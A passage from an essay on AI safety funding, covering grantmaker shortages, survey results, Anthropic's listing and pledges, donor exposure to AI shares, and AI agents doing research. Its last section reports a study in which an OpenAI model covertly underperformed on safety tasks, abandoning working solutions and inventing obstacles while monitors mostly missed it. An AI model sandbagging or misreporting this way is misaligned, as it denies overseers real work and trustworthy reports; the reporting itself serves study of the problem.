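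More grantmakers would help only if they had good projects to fund. Favaloro, who made technical grants at Open Philanthropy, agreed that a shortage of staff had held back its giving, but had also been surprised by how few excellent projects were ready for funding. Luke Muehlhauser similarly wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that Coefficient had received no good applications for many critical gaps, and had closed an open call so that its staff could look for founders.

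Coefficient has since begun offering much more money through Project Tailwind, which gives founders up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation, with more for teams that have a strong record. Twenty million dollars is about 78 times the median grant that Open Philanthropy used to make.

These limits can change. Hazell's team tripled its staff in a year and made about three times as many grants, which Hazell thought were about as good as before. This is a grantmaker's judgement of their own team's grants, and it may take years to learn whether the new projects worked. Still, it suggests the field had not run out of worthwhile projects at its previous size. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* argues that without more grantmakers, much of the new money could take years to reach anyone, while transformative AI approaches rapidly. The shortage of people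 is therefore a reason to hire more, but only a weak reason to raise less money.

The summit's participants broadly agreed that talent was the binding constraint, and they were lukewarm about putting more into alignment. On a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), work on AI that seizes power because its goals are wrong averaged −0.14. Work on people who use AI to seize power averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 wanted more of it. Asked to pick up to three fields that needed significantly more resources, only 15 per cent chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth of 14. Advocacy, policy, campaigns aimed at companies and relations between China and the United States ranked highest.

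The question was about the next dollar or hour, and technical work already gets a large part of the money, so the result is not a vote to cut alignment research. Some respondents may also have assumed a fixed total, in which case wanting more of one thing meant wanting less of another. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned AI, and those who expected it later leaned clearly against. One critic guessed that the people at the summit represented about 30 per cent of thinking on the subject, and said that widely read papers circulated among them had promoted concern about human takeover. The organisers replied that many participants had probably answered before reading those papers.

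### How more money could do harm

Some safety research also makes AI more capable, and a bigger safety budget funds more of this research too. The problem is greatest in work on making models reliable or easy to direct, because companies can sell the results. Project Tailwind is open to start-ups as well as charities, and a start-up's best customers for safety tools may be the companies racing to build stronger models. A funder that refuses such projects would lose some of the most useful safety work.

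More spending can also raise the cost of researchers without producing more research. The Counterfactual proposes paying senior researchers $500,000 to $1 million a year to leave capability work for safety. Each move would help both by adding a safety researcher and by taking one away from capability work. But if competition for staff raised the cost of all 600 technical researchers from $300,000 to $600,000 a year, the extra $180 million in annual spending would fund no additional research.

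Many of the new donors will come from AI companies, which could narrow what gets funded. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports a prediction that such donors will be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". Groups that want to halt AI development, such as PauseAI, may receive little of the money. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 revision of Anthropic's safety policy, has noted that the company's employees could become major donors to the nonprofits that might review its safety claims. Those nonprofits would then depend on donors who gain financially from a favorable review.

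Spending a lot on political advocacy too quickly risks a backlash. In *The Flood*, Leicht argues that Washington has only a handful of AI safety advocacy groups, most of which take the same tactical approach. Giving them a fortune would attract opponents and suspicion, and could make politicians avoid the subject. Leicht wants donors to build a wider range of groups first, but The Counterfactual would put billions into media and political campaigns soon because those industries can absorb the money. It notes that the AI industry spent $105 million on lobbying the US government in 2025. If donors followed The Counterfactual's advice, counts of AI safety spending could rise by billions without any growth in alignment research.

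### What the Anthropic listing could add

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, valuing the company at $1.5 trillion. Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares, a pledge worth $112 billion at the listing price, the Associated Press reported. In March, when investors valued the company at $380 billion, Transformer put the same pledge at $37.8 billion.

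The company also plans to set aside 5 per cent of its shares, about $75 billion, for an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Little of this money is certain to go to alignment work. According to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, the fund might support established nonprofits or give money directly to particular groups. Anthropic gave the effect of AI on jobs as an example of a cause, and ruled out lobbying and political gifts. It had not yet decided how the fund would work or who would choose the recipients.

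Employees are a third source, though many must wait until spring 2027. Anthropic matches their gifts of shares.

Nobody has published an estimate of how much will go to alignment, so the table is based on assumptions. The first is that the founders give their $112 billion evenly over 20 years, or $5.6 billion a year. The table then uses two possible shares for AI risk, about a tenth, which is what effective altruists gave in 2019, and about half, which is what Coefficient planned to give in 2026. As before, a third to a half of AI safety money is assumed to pay for technical research.

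| Share for AI safety | AI safety, a year | Technical research, a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $560m | $190m–$280m |
| 50% | $2.8bn | $930m–$1.4bn |

If half the technical research concerned alignment, the founders would add roughly $90 million to $700 million a year, compared with about $100 million from all philanthropists in 2025. Even the low figure would nearly double philanthropic funding.

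The weakest assumption is about when the money will be given. The pledge has no published schedule, and the historian Benjamin Soskis told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". But people who expect AI to transform the world within a few years have a reason to give early, and Adam Nash, whose company Daffy manages charitable accounts for Anthropic staff, says those staff are already giving.

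Estimates for the whole industry are larger and even less specific. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. Stan notes that this projection is modelled and depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public. If 1 per cent went to alignment, that would be $400 million a year, but health, poverty and animal welfare groups are preparing to ask for the same money.

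### Donors who own AI shares

Most of this money would shrink if AI companies lost their value. Chen listed this danger first in a set of questions for grantmakers, published in November 2026 with comments from about five people. One commenter reported that Claude, Anthropic's AI, put the chance of the 80 per cent fall Chen asked about at 10 per cent. The commenter would have guessed higher, if anything.

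A 10 per cent chance of losing 80 per cent is dangerous because the donors would all lose money at the same time, even though the average loss is 8 per cent, which a charity could plan for. Coefficient, the OpenAI Foundation and the Survival and Flourishing Fund account for 71 per cent of the giving that Manifund expects in 2026, and the main donors behind all three own, or have given away, large stakes in AI companies.

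Moskovitz's exposure is harder to measure than the OpenAI Foundation's, which is clear from its accounts. He and Cari Tuna moved their Anthropic shares into an unnamed nonprofit in 2025. Protos reports that Forbes first valued the holding at $500 million and later thought it could be as much as 0.8 per cent of the company. At the listing price, 0.8 per cent would be worth $12 billion, more than the $10.1 billion in assets that their foundation, Good Ventures, reported in its latest available tax filing. Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to TRT Haber's *Anthropic yatırımcısı Tallinn*.

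If these three funders cut their giving by 80 per cent, the 2026 total would fall from $1.85 billion to about $800 million, which is still more than in 2025. Recipients that had already expanded would be worse off than that comparison suggests. Good Ventures also owns hundreds of ordinary shares, which would limit its losses unless the whole market fell, as some Anthropic employees told one of Chen's commenters it would.

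Charities had to return many of FTX's gifts, but Jeff Kaufman, a researcher who has written about the expected Anthropic donations, told Transformer that recipients could keep gifts of legitimately earned shares even if the industry later collapsed. A charity would be protected from a crash if it sold its shares on receipt, but not if it had only been promised a donation.

How much a crash would matter also depends on its cause. A stall in AI progress would make alignment less urgent. But if the cause were a government-imposed pause, or an accident that frightened investors, safety researchers would gain valuable time just as their funding fell. *Ariels Shortform*, by the forum user Ariel_, argues that people who work on AI safety should keep at most 10 to 20 per cent of their wealth in AI, so that they don't have a financial stake in whether a pause happens. Owning AI shares need not determine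 a person's views, though, since Tallinn owns some and has called for a temporary halt to the training of new models.

Donors could reduce the danger by selling AI shares now and holding the proceeds for later grants. If the shares kept rising, they would have less to give than if they had held on to them. But if the shares fell, they would still have money for grants when other donors had less.

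### When AI systems do the research

The shortage of researchers matters less if AI systems can do the work. The agents in Anthropic's safety project of April 2026 used about $22.50 of compute an hour. A human researcher who costs $600,000 a year and works 2,000 hours costs $300 an hour. At the agents' rate, $1 billion would buy about 44 million hours of work, 37 times the hours that all 600 technical researchers work in a year.

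Spending could then grow much faster than the number of people, and the main cost would be chips. That would weaken the argument that the field cannot absorb more money. A dollar would also be more useful later, when the agents are better, although in Gan's model it is better to use safety compute early.

People would still have to choose the questions and check the answers. The April project had a performance score that showed whether the agents were succeeding, but much of alignment has no such score. Participants at the February summit disagreed about whether automated alignment research is a real strategy or, as one side put it, just building a superintelligence and hoping for the best.

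Safety researchers also have to compete for compute. Charities must rent chips in a market where AI companies are investing $1 trillion a year, and researchers inside those companies compete with colleagues who can promise revenue. Companies do give some compute away, and Protos reports that METR gets substantial free use of their models for testing. Manifund's list has no entry for such gifts, so it will leave out more of the resources going to safety as AI agents do more of the work.

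A more serious difficulty is that an AI system may do safety research badly without anyone noticing. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Astra had abandoned working solutions and invented obstacles during some safety work. OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks. It completed about 10 per cent of the graded items when OpenAI described the task as safety research, and about 16 per cent when OpenAI described it as capability research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no difference.

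The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. Some tasks involved things like teaching models to evade monitoring, and OpenAI thought an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of them. The model instead kept working but did less, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this. The gap widened during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

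If the same gap applied to all safety research, and results rose in proportion to compute, a safety team would need 1.6 times as much compute as a capability team to get the same amount done. Anthropic's estimated $700 million a year would then achieve as much as $440 million spent on capability research. Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly, and other models may have no gap at all. But a funder who plans to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on AI researchers should first pay for matched tests like OpenAI's, which would cost very little by comparison.
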